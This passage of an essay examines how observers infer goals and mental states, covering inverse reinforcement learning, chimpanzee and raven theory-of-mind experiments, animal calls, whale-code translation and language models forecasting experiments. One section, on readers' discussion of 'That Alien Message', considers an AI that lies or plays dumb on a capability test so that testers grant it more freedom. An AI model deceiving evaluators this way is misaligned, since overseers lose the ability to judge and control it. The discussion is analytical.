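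An observer does not have to build the second environment. Cao and colleagues point out that watching two agents is enough if they want the same things but differ suitably in how much they care about the future. A passive observer might find such a pair in the wild, or might watch one herd in two valleys. But the observer would have to know λ and γ, and also that the two animals wanted the same things, which is already a fact about their psychology.

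An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect agent, which takes the better path whether it is slightly better or enormously better. If the agent errs by a known rule and rarely makes mistakes when a lot is at stake, an observer can infer how much it cares from how often it errs. This is why Cao and colleagues can recover the size of the rewards as well as their order. But an observer who is wrong about the rule will misjudge how much everything matters to the agent. With the reversed creature, both methods would fit its behaviour perfectly and yet infer the opposite of its goals.

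### Agents and their maps

These methods start with something the experimenter already takes to be an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes using interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that goes right to reach cheese will go left if someone moves the cheese there. It may also change direction if the floor becomes so slippery that stepping one way carries it the other way. A clockwork mouse would keep stepping right in either case.

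The mouse and the toy look the same in a film where the cheese never moves, so an observer using this definition has to intervene or happen to see the cheese move. The observer also has to give the mouse a chance to learn about the change. A mouse that hasn't yet discovered that the floor is slippery will behave like the toy for its first few steps, and an experimenter who stopped watching then would misclassify it as a toy.

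Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, including goals that take many steps, must contain a model of its surroundings that predicts what its actions will do. Someone who can set the agent's goals can extract that model by watching its choices.

Suppose you want to know what chance a robot thinks it has of landing a certain jump. You offer it a choice of two goals: to land at most r of its next 100 jumps, or to land more than r. You design the goals so that its first move shows which one it has picked. If the jump works 70 per cent of the time and the robot knows this, it will switch from the second goal to the first when r reaches 70. You can find the switch in seven offers by halving the range of possible values each time. Your estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and as the agent gets better at achieving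 them. An agent that looks only one step ahead needn't have a model of its chances, and even if it has one, its choices needn't reveal it.

This method nearly reverses the maze experiments, where the experimenter knew what the agent's actions would do and had to find out its goals. Here the experimenter sets the goals and finds out what the agent expects. The method suits a robot built to follow instructions, but not an animal with its own purposes, because the experimenter would have to know those purposes first.

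### Help from the subject

A subject that wants the observer to understand can help much more by choosing examples than by answering questions. The creature that eats sweet fruit could hold up two pieces, one just sweet enough to eat and one not quite sweet enough. Those two examples would fix the limit as precisely as the observer's ten offers or the 2,000 fruits in the wild. This works only if the creature is honest, knows its own limit and realises that the observer wants to learn it.

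The aliens who spent so long on the word "rock" were willing teachers, but they got that last part wrong.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this kind of teaching as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine both try to get the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is, so the person has a reason to act informatively. Someone alone in a kitchen would just make their favourite dish, but with a machine watching they might first point out two others that they also like. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that this lets the person actively clear up the machine's uncertainty. It adds that the proposal covers only one environment, in which some of the person's goals may still be impossible to identify. For example, a helpful person in a kitchen reveals little about what they would want at sea. The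 paper suggests combining the proposal with several tasks.

Language helps a great deal once the observer understands the words, because people can talk about things that aren't present, such as the sea while standing in a kitchen. To understand the words, the observer must first get past Quine's "gavagai" problem of working out what they refer to. Even then, language doesn't rule out the reversed creature, because speaking is also behaviour. If the creature that loves A answers "yes" when asked whether it wants A, so does the self-defeating creature that hates A.

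### How the subject reacts

The figure of 596 to 1 is based on the assumption that one creature made all ten choices with the same goals. By the fifth trial, it may have learned that walking to A makes the observer go away. It may also have formed a habit or come to like A because good things happen there. The first choice is the least affected by the experiment, but it gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The observer could instead test ten creatures once each, but would then have to assume, as with the two herds, that they all want the same thing.

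Answers can also mislead when nobody intends them to. Some readers of *That Alien Message* saw this problem in Pearson's plan to stop work on any AI that came up with general relativity. One pointed out that if the theory were wrong and the AI could see the mistake, it would suggest something better. The tester, looking for Einstein's equations, might then decide that the AI wasn't very clever and could safely have more freedom. Another reader suggested that the AI's answer might be too difficult for anyone to understand, so the testers would learn nothing from it.

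The same discussion raised a simpler worry, that an AI clever enough to fail the test would lie. Suppose an observer asks strangers whether they are friendly. The friendly ones all say yes, and half of the unfriendly ones lie and say yes too. A friendly stranger is then only twice as likely to say yes as an unfriendly one. Lies are harder to deal with than random mistakes, because asking the same stranger repeatedly would average out mistakes but doesn't help if anyone who lies once will keep lying. If all the unfriendly strangers lie, both groups always say yes and the question is useless.

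A subject can also learn from a question that somebody is asking, what they don't know, and perhaps which answer they hope for. A passive observer reveals none of this. If a creature worked out that its ten choices would decide how people treated it afterwards, it would have a good reason to choose differently, and researchers using the maze methods would mistake the performance for its goals.

Yudkowsky's aliens are in this position. They can intervene in the humans' world whenever they like, and eventually they let the humans reply. By then the humans have decided to act stupid, and every reply is part of the act.

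## What humans have learned about other animals

The humans in *That Alien Message* look at pictures for millennia before they can send a reply. Scientists who study animals have never had to wait that long to interact with their subjects. They can watch wild chimpanzees for decades without interfering, but they can also hide a banana and see who looks for it. Their work is the best real evidence of how much an observer can learn by watching and how much more by experimenting.

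Much of this evidence comes from one long dispute. In 1978 the American psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute mental states, which nobody can observe directly, to others. Like the scientists studying it, a chimpanzee observes others, and the scientists have to find out whether it works out what its companions see and know or only predicts what they will do next.

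### Competing for food

A dominant chimpanzee takes almost any food it can see and reach, so a subordinate does best to go for food the dominant can't see. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species), Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) used this rivalry to test what the subordinate understands. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, they put the two animals in rooms on opposite sides of a third room with two pieces of food in it. Each animal could look in under a partly raised door and see the other looking. In some trials, one piece was visible only to the subordinate.

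The subordinate chimpanzees often got the piece of food that the dominant couldn't see. They could have managed this without knowing anything about sight, by avoiding whichever piece the dominant was walking towards. Hare and colleagues therefore gave some subordinates a small head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in. The researchers concluded from the results that chimpanzees know what others can and can't see.

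Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, were not convinced by the earlier experiment. They point out that only nine chimpanzees had served as subordinates in the 27 pairs, each appearing in one to six of them. Nobody had filmed the trials. Instead, two experimenters had agreed after each trial which way the subordinate had been heading.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. The subordinates also ended up with more of the hidden food than of the visible food. That proves little, because once the dominant has taken the visible piece and left, only the hidden piece remains. The subordinate's first choice is the better test, and they found no consistent preference there. Even the animals that tended to go for the food behind a barrier did so whether or not the barrier blocked the dominant's view.

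In 2007 Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello replicated the original result when the pieces of food were far apart, but not when they were close together. The distance may explain why the two laboratories disagreed, since a subordinate gains little by choosing carefully when the dominant can easily take both pieces.

### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that even a perfect replication would not settle the main question. They accept that chimpanzees form general ideas about behaviour. A chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair can recognise a threat display and expect a charge without thinking about anger. It could also learn that a dominant chimpanzee that has faced a piece of food will probably go for it.

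A chimpanzee with a theory of mind would reason that a dominant chimpanzee facing the food has seen it, knows where it is, and will go for it. A chimpanzee that tracks only behaviour would predict that a dominant facing food will go for it, without inferring what the dominant sees or knows. Both would stay away from the food. The logical problem is that these two kinds of animal act alike in most situations, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1, and observing the behaviour barely helps to decide between them.

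Better controls don't necessarily settle the question. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello followed up the first study by varying what the dominant had seen. In one version, after a dominant had watched someone hide the food, they sometimes swapped in a different dominant that hadn't. Subordinates were more willing to approach the food when the newcomer was there. Povinelli and Vonk reply that a subordinate could do this by remembering which rival was present and facing the food when it was hidden.

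They don't think simplicity favours the view that chimpanzees infer what others see. A chimpanzee that infers seeing from the direction of a face must first notice that direction, so it needs every ability of one that only reads behaviour, as well as the ability to make the inference. They are also suspicious of people's judgement on this question. If humans evolved a habit of explaining behaviour by mental states, and chimpanzees didn't, the two species would still behave in many of the same ways, and humans would inevitably see minds like their own in chimpanzees.

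According to Povinelli and Vonk, the situations that matter most to wild chimpanzees are the least informative about their psychology, because evolution is most likely to have given the animals special rules for those situations. Another thousand hours of film would do little to help a passive observer, since it would mostly show such situations.

### Goggles and buckets

*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes an experiment that the British psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed in 1998. Chimpanzees would try on goggles of two colours, one pair transparent and the other opaque, and then meet others wearing the same goggles. Nothing about the wearers would reveal who could see, so the chimpanzees could work it out only from their own experience of wearing the goggles.

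Povinelli and Vonk adapted this test to use buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and can't see, but she can see through a blue one. Later she can beg for food from either of two people, one wearing a red bucket and the other a blue one. The colours have to be arbitrary, and she must never have watched anyone else behave while wearing the buckets. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that she thinks of that person as seeing her.

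Suppose, for illustration, that a chimpanzee that understands sight picks blue with probability 0.9, and one that knows only rules about behaviour picks it with probability 0.5. If nine out of ten chimpanzees picked blue, the likelihood ratio would be

$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40$$

In the wild, almost no footage would be this informative, because chimpanzees don't meet strangers in coloured buckets.

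The first results of such tests were mixed. Chimpanzees didn't beg more from a person whose visor they knew to be see-through than from one whose visor was opaque. But in Karg (2015), chimpanzees competing with a person tried to steal food more often from behind an opaque screen than from behind a similar-looking one they had seen through. Dogs failed a similar test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. Failures are hard to interpret because an animal may understand what someone sees but not care, or not connect it with begging.

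In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggle test with a test of false belief in 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier decorated with tinsel while an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it. The cloth was see-through from close up for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked identical from a distance.

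Every ape then watched the same video. A character dressed as an ape hides an object in one of two boxes while a man looks on. The man goes behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the two boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the watching ape is looking. An ape that thinks the man saw nothing from behind the barrier should expect him to try the first box.

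Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, while those that knew it as see-through had no clear preference. If the barrier made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the groups about three times in a hundred. However, 17 of the 47 apes provided no data because they looked at neither box during the reach, and the apes' first looks didn't differ between the groups. Researchers have also had trouble reproducing results from this type of test, and this version in particular, with human adults and infants.

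A different method gave a result in the same direction. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that great apes as a group passed a test in which they could help someone who was mistaken. Human one-year-olds also pass this test.

### Ravens and a peephole

Ravens hide spare food and steal what other ravens have hidden. When another raven can see them, they hide food more quickly and avoid going back to it. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) used this behavior in a version of the goggle test without goggles.

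In one experiment, hand-raised birds hid food in one of two adjoining rooms. The windows between the rooms had covers, each with a peephole about 2 cm wide. The researchers first measured how each bird hid food when the windows were open and when both the windows and the peepholes were shut. Then they taught the birds to look through a peephole, watch a person bury cheese next door, and go round to dig it up. One of the ten birds was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.

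In the test, the researchers covered the windows, opened one peephole, and played the sounds of another raven from a hidden loudspeaker in the empty room next door. The nine birds finished hiding their food faster than they had when everything was shut, and went back less often to improve the hiding place. They behaved much as they did with the windows open, though with so few birds a small difference could easily go unnoticed. They had never seen another raven at a peephole, so they couldn't have learned how ravens behave there.

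Bugnyar and colleagues interpret this using an idea from the psychologist Andrew Whiten. Suppose an animal reacts to five different signs that someone is watching, and each sign affects four kinds of behaviour. Separate rules for every combination would require 20 links. An animal with a single internal state that means "seen" needs only nine, five leading into the state and four leading out. It can also add an open peephole to the signs and immediately adjust all four behaviours. This answers part of Povinelli and Vonk's argument about simplicity, though they had accepted that some imaginable data could favour a theory of mind in this way.

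The ravens' understanding had limits. A bird that knew exactly what a watcher could see would have hidden food beside the wall with the open peephole, out of view. On average the ravens made 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the sceptics reply

Kano and colleagues concede that both experiments have a remaining weakness. An ape could learn from its own experience that the cloth blocks straight lines between eyes and objects, then apply the rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear line to it. Because this rule involves only cloth, eyes and geometry, the ape could use it without considering anyone's inner experience.

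The philosopher Kristin Andrews had already made a similar point about the buckets in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, arguing that Povinelli and Vonk's proposed test fails under their own criticism. A chimpanzee might learn only that she can't respond to anyone while wearing the red bucket, and expect the same of other wearers. Instead of testing predictions, Andrews would prefer to test whether chimpanzees look for an explanation when somebody behaves oddly.

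These replies are logically sound, but each one has made the sceptics' explanation more complicated. They first proposed that animals respond to where others face. Their rule now has to include a barrier's invisible properties, which the animal learns from its own visual experience and applies to what others can see. An animal that followed this rule in enough situations would understand most of what people mean by "seeing", apart from what seeing is like.

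The dispute has most recently turned to whether apes can recognize ignorance in others. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, aged 13, 25 and 43, at a table with three upturned cups. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one cup while his human partner sat opposite, behind a screen with or without a window. After the screen came down, the partner wondered aloud where the food was for ten seconds, then chose a cup. If he found the food, the bonobo got it.

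Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the hiding and 24 with one who hadn't. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner hadn't seen. The odds of pointing with a knowledgeable partner were 0.29 times the odds with an ignorant one. For example, a bonobo that pointed in 80 per cent of trials with an ignorant partner would point in about 54 per cent of trials with a knowledgeable one. One of the three bonobos also took part in a control test and pointed much less when there was nobody to point for.

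Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, liken a pointing bonobo to a prisoner chained in a dungeon who sees a stranger walk past the window where the key is lying. The prisoner would point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knew. A bonobo might likewise point whenever he has no idea what his partner will do. Royka and Santos suggest testing whether bonobos expect a person who doesn't know where food is to look for information, or are surprised when he finds it on his first guess among 50 places.

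Another reply, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025), offers an explanation based on rewards. Before and during the test, the bonobos had many trials in which a partner who had seen the food being hidden always revealed it, so they learned that they didn't have to point. When the partner hadn't seen it being hidden and the bonobo kept still, the partner found the food only one time in three. The bonobos therefore had a reason to point even if they weren't thinking about what he knew. Townrow and Krupenye report no sign of learning during the test.

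The sample is also tiny, at three animals. The primatologist Catherine Crockford calls the work a valuable contribution but notes that the effect appeared in at least two of the three (Michigan Public, 2025). In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) agree that their experiment alone can't rule out the dungeon explanation, and they welcome the proposed tests.

### What calls mean

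Crockford and her colleagues found in 2012 that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when their companions hadn't noticed it. Such signals may be more direct evidence about animals' minds, but an observer has to establish that a sound is a warning before asking whom it is for, and recordings alone rarely show that.

In the classic case, Thomas Struhsaker noticed in the 1960s that vervet monkeys in Kenya gave different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Watching the monkeys couldn't show what the calls did, because a monkey that ran up a tree might have been responding to the call, the leopard or other monkeys running.

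In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler separated these causes by hiding a loudspeaker near wild vervets and playing recorded alarm calls when no predator was around. The monkeys tended to run into trees after a leopard call. They looked up after an eagle call and down at the ground around them after a snake call. The researchers had moved from observation to intervention, or from "seeing" to "doing" in the causal hierarchy.

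Playback experiments like this don't fully settle what a call means. The leopard call might mean "leopard" or "get up a tree", and vervets would run for the trees in either case. This is Quine's "gavagai" problem, and more experiments can reduce it but not remove it. In 1999 Klaus Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth played Diana monkeys in Ivory Coast a recording of another monkey's eagle alarm, then an eagle's shriek five minutes later. The monkeys gave few alarm calls in response to the shriek, as though they already knew about the eagle, but they gave many when the first recording was a leopard alarm. They had apparently remembered the kind of predator as well as the sound.

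In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues used a computer to find a pattern in elephant calls, then tested it by playing calls back to elephants. They analysed 469 rumbles from wild African elephants in Kenya, in which 101 callers had addressed 117 others. A machine-learning program identified the intended recipient from the sound of the rumble in 27.5 per cent of cases, against about 8 per cent for a comparison model. The researchers then played rumbles to 17 elephants, which approached the loudspeaker and answered faster when the caller had originally been addressing them.

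This is good evidence that elephant rumbles contain something like a name. But Pardo and colleagues couldn't isolate the part of the rumble that served as the name, and it remained unclear whether different callers use the same name for the same elephant. A program can find a statistical link between a rumble and its addressee even when no one knows which sounds make up the name.

In 2016, Yossi Yovel and two colleagues analyzed about 15,000 calls of captive Egyptian fruit bats. Their program could often identify which bat was calling and whether it was squabbling over food, sleeping space, perching or mating. They did not play the calls back to bats, so they could not determine which of these differences other bats notice. A recording may well contain information about the caller's throat that bats don't use.

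The newest evidence on bonobos comes almost entirely from observation. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend followed 30 wild adults in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and published their results in 2025. For each of 700 recordings, they noted more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these features to place each type of call on a kind of map, where calls from similar situations lie close together. Then they checked whether the position of a combination of calls depended on the positions of the individual calls in it.

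Four call combinations passed, and in three of them one call seemed to change the meaning of the other instead of just adding to it. English has both kinds of combination. A "tall thief" is a thief who is also tall, but "good" in "good thief" can describe the person's skill at stealing rather than their character.

The bonobo result is impressive, and it is about as much as careful watching can provide. It shows the situations in which bonobos call, but a call may go with a situation without telling listeners about it. In 2016, Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues used playback to test a combination of calls in a small bird called the Japanese tit. One call makes other tits look around for danger, and another makes them approach. When the researchers played the first call followed by the second, the birds did both. When they reversed the order, the birds mostly did neither. Observation alone could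 not have shown this, because the birds don't use the reversed order.

### What recordings of sperm whales have yielded

Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. The whales live far from people and spend most of their time deep underwater, so studying them is close to passive observation. Project CETI uses machine learning to try to understand their communication.

In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean. They described each coda by its rhythm, its tempo, how its length gradually changed from one coda to the next, and whether the whale added an extra click. They found 18 rhythms and five tempos. Whales also adjusted their timing to match each other during an exchange. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks also differ in frequency, and compared these differences to those between human vowels.

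These findings show that whales could convey a lot of information in codas, but not that they do. Eighteen rhythms and five tempos make 90 possible combinations, which can carry at most log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits per coda. How much another whale learns from a coda depends on the mutual information between the coda and something that whale cares about, which counting patterns can't measure. Some codas vary between large social groups called clans, and probably help whales recognise their own clan. Beyond that, nobody has established what a particular coda means.

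### Translating without a dictionary

Computers can learn to translate between two human languages without examples of translated sentences, so researchers have asked whether they could do the same for whales. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which this would succeed. They define a good translation as what an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would say. Where English lacks the words, she might say only "something about echolocation".

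Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with Welsh. The reader has four English sentences, which say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. The reader also has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in all three, so it probably has to do with eating. Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" probably means shark. The other thing sharks eat is salmon, so "eog" must be salmon, which leaves "bennog" for herring.

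This works because the Welsh speakers and the English speakers mostly agree about who eats whom. In the mathematical version, English has words for n things, the other language for r of them, and each thing has on average d known relations to others. The two sides agree to a degree α, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none. After m sentences, the translator's error is, up to a constant factor, at most

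$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

More recordings shrink the second term but not the first. If two animals have exactly the same relations to all the others, no one can tell their names apart, however many sentences are recorded. A richer language, with a larger d, has fewer such ties, but if the agreement α halves, d has to be four times as large to compensate. In simulations with nine words and ten possible meanings, where the program had over 3.6 million dictionaries to choose from, languages with more words were easier to translate.

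Goldwasser and colleagues' other model assumes no grammar. It relies on most wrong translations being nonsense. An English language model, for instance, can estimate how plausible a translation is. They gave one a message in which a whale comes back from the reef and mentions sea turtles there. When they changed the first "reef" to "ocean basin", the whole message became about 10,000 times less probable. A translator that made the same mistake throughout would place the turtles in the deep ocean, where they don't live.

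The amount of data this needs depends on how long a description the translator requires. If α is the share of messages that both sides rule out as nonsense, |Θ| the number of possible translators, and |T| the number of different things the whales say, then with probability 1 − δ

$$\text{error} \le \frac{6}{\alpha}\,\max\!\left(\frac{1}{m}, \frac{16}{|T|}\right)\ln\frac{6|\Theta|}{\delta}$$

If α = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and the translator takes only 1,000 bits to describe, the researchers would need about 84,000 recorded messages to guarantee an error below 10 per cent, and the whales would have to say at least 1.3 million different things. One of the leading translation programs they cite has five billion parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, the guarantee would require over 400 billion messages. These are worst-case figures, and real translators often need far less data. But Sharma and colleagues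 had fewer than 9,000 codas, and a coda may be only a fraction of a message.

The theory also assumes that somebody has already turned the sounds into text, which requires knowing which differences between clicks matter. It assumes that one of the candidate translators is correct and never gives two different messages the same translation. The language model must also give some probability to the correct translation of everything whales say. Because the model learned what is plausible from human writing, a false but familiar translation could score higher than the true one if whales know things about the deep sea that people don't. Finally, the bounds don't account for how long a computer would take to find the best translator.

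Even a fluent translation would be hard to check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. An observer with only recordings could likewise accept a faulty translation without knowing it.

### Obstacles to talking back

In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, a 2023 essay, Yovel and the biologist Oded Rechavi consider what it would take to do better. They name three requirements that are hard to meet. A machine must use the animal's own signals, not ones that people have taught the animal. It must use them in several kinds of situations, not just one, such as courtship or alarm. And the animal must respond measurably, as it would to a member of its own species.

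Researchers have built robotic honeybees that perform the bees' own waggle dance and send real bees towards a chosen place. Researchers can measure the bees' response, but the robot works in only this one situation. Nobody can use it to ask a bee anything else, and bees may not communicate anything else through the dance.

A response by itself can also mean very little. In 2021, researchers off Alaska played a recorded call to a humpback whale named Twain, who circled their boat and answered for about 20 minutes, matching the intervals between the calls. The researchers thought the recording was a greeting or contact call. If so, the exchange may have been only a repeated greeting.

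More computing power would help find patterns in the calls, but it wouldn't remove any of the three obstacles. Somebody would still have to play a sound to an animal and know what to look for in its reaction.

### How much depends on kinship

Humans have had the most help in knowing what to look for. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler could interpret their results because they knew that eagles come from above, and that a monkey turning its face to the sky is using its eyes. Bugnyar and colleagues could test ravens because people had long watched ravens hide food. Kano and colleagues kept their apes' attention by showing them a quarrel between a man and an ape-like intruder, which they expected apes to find exciting. In each case, the researchers drew their hypotheses from passive observation and shared biology, then used interaction to distinguish between them.

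Chimpanzees and humans shared a common ancestor about six million years ago. Ravens are much more distant relatives, but they too have eyes, get hungry and lose food to thieves. The language model used to judge whales' remarks was trained on text about reefs and turtles, because people and whales live on the same planet. An observer of aliens might have none of this in common with them. It could watch a creature lift part of its body after a noise and not know whether the movement was a sign of fear, a greeting or part of digestion.

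Being closely related to a species can also mislead observers, if Povinelli and Vonk are right that people can't help seeing human minds in apes. An observer of aliens might avoid that error, but mainly because it would have so little basis for any interpretation. Even though Kanzi, the oldest of the three bonobos, grew up among people and learned to communicate with them using printed symbols, psychologists still disagree about whether he realised that the man across the table didn't know where the food was.

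## What language models have learned about people from text

In 2008, one reader of *That Alien Message* noted that an AI that could read the internet wouldn't have to rely on a few webcam frames. Another thought internet access would mean "Game Over", because the internet holds enough information for an AI to work out anything about us that it could use. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are the nearest thing to a real test of this. They have no childhood, hunger or family to draw on, and have learned whatever they know about human psychology almost entirely from records.

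A good deal of writing is directly about minds. Someone might write, "I kept meaning to ring her, but I thought she was still angry, and when I found out she wasn't, I was too ashamed." That sentence reveals a goal, a false belief, a feeling and an admission that staying silent was a mistake, while a video of the writer would show only that they didn't make the call.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, and text supplies some of the missing information. A smoker who relapses every evening appears to want to smoke, but he may write that he wants to stop. The observer still has to assume that people mostly mean what they write, but that assumption covers a great many cases.

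But people are often wrong about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. An observer that had read only their explanations would have learned how people explain their choices but been wrong about the cause.

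### Reading, experiments and feedback

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word, called a token. Training reduces the average loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, read about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is some 20 million times as much data as the three webcam frames.

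Pretraining is passive observation, but some of the text reports the results of experiments. A model that reads about researchers playing recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys from hidden loudspeakers learns what happens when somebody intervenes, even though it has never intervened itself.

Later training is less passive. Fine-tuning on experiments gives the model more records of what people did when researchers deliberately changed their situation. Feedback training is interactive, because people or other programs rate the model's answers and the training adjusts the model to produce answers that rate higher. Almost every commercial chatbot has had feedback training, so researchers can't attribute its abilities to learning from existing text alone. The clearest evidence comes from comparing a model before and after the extra training.

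### Forecasting experiments

A model that has learned how people behave should be able to predict the results of experiments it hasn't read about. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work from 2024 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in many social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. In 2026 *Nature* published a study of such predictions led by the Harvard psychology researcher Ashwini Ashokkumar. The economist Bickley welcomed the results but warned that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

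The most careful test so far uses experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) collected plans that economists had registered before running their studies and gave them to the models without the results or web access. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a visitor to a shop bought something. After checks on how well the questions matched the published results, she had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

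The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested fairly only on papers released from May 2026 onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

Astra's errors were small, but so were most of the real effects, so a better measure is how much it improved on simple guesses. Its average squared error was 0.0213, about 47 per cent lower than the 0.0400 from always predicting no effect and 39 per cent lower than the 0.0348 from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of the remaining error was noise in the experiments. In the studies where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's error was 62 per cent lower than that of always predicting no effect.

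The models also estimated their uncertainty reasonably well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the time. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was overconfident, and its ranges contained the result 65.3 per cent of the time.

The models could have seen leaked results, so Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. A model's forecasts still beat the average of the remaining papers after the papers it had forecast best were removed. The influence of the researchers' own expertise is harder to remove. Researchers usually say in their plans what they expect to find, and they choose treatments they have some reason to believe in, so the models' forecasts partly relied on their judgement.

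Vivalt's results are strong evidence that language models can predict the effects of interventions. An observer generally can't work out these effects from watching alone, but the models had read about many earlier interventions. Her study can't show how much those reports, ordinary writing about people, and feedback training each contributed to the models' accuracy.

### When realistic answers give the wrong effect

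Another way to forecast an experiment is to have a model play each participant in turn. Li and Ji (2026) tried this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models read a profile of each person, with details such as age, politics and household appliances, and predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to do a task that paid for tree planting.

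The models' predictions for individuals were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as accurate as two standard statistical methods, which were off by 23 and 24 points. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical methods.

A model can predict each group's score fairly closely and still get the effect wrong, because an effect is the difference between two groups. Suppose people score 62 without a message and 63 with it, and a model predicts 60 and 70. Its predictions are off by only 2 and 7 points, but it predicts an effect of 10 points when the real effect is 1. Li and Ji found that choosing instructions by how realistic the individual answers looked could make the predicted effects less accurate. Showing the models answers from similar real people produced the most realistic individual answers,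 but it increased the error in the effects in eight of nine cases.

The models did worst on the tree task, the only one of the three outcomes that measured what people did. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was barely correlated with planting trees (0.11). Among the people simulated by one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji had the model reason from a theory in which values lead to beliefs and beliefs to action. Reversing a message's argument generally lowered the model's estimates of how much the message would change attitudes, but had no consistent effect on its estimates for the tree task.

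The simulated people's behavior matched their stated opinions much more closely than real people's does. One would expect this mistake from an observer that had learned psychology from what people say about themselves. Li and Ji used small, old models, though, and tested only climate experiments. Vivalt used far stronger models and asked them for the effect directly. Neither study tried the other's method, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

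Training on experiments seems to help language models predict individual responses. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a language model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than those of the same model without this training, so the experiments added to what the model had learned from reading.

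### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to train a model on experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They then had the model predict the choices of participants they had left out of the training.

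Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, equivalent to giving the option a person picked a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. The loss was 0.56 (57 per cent) for models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments, and 0.58 (56 per cent) for Llama without the fine-tuning. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent, although some experiments had more than two.

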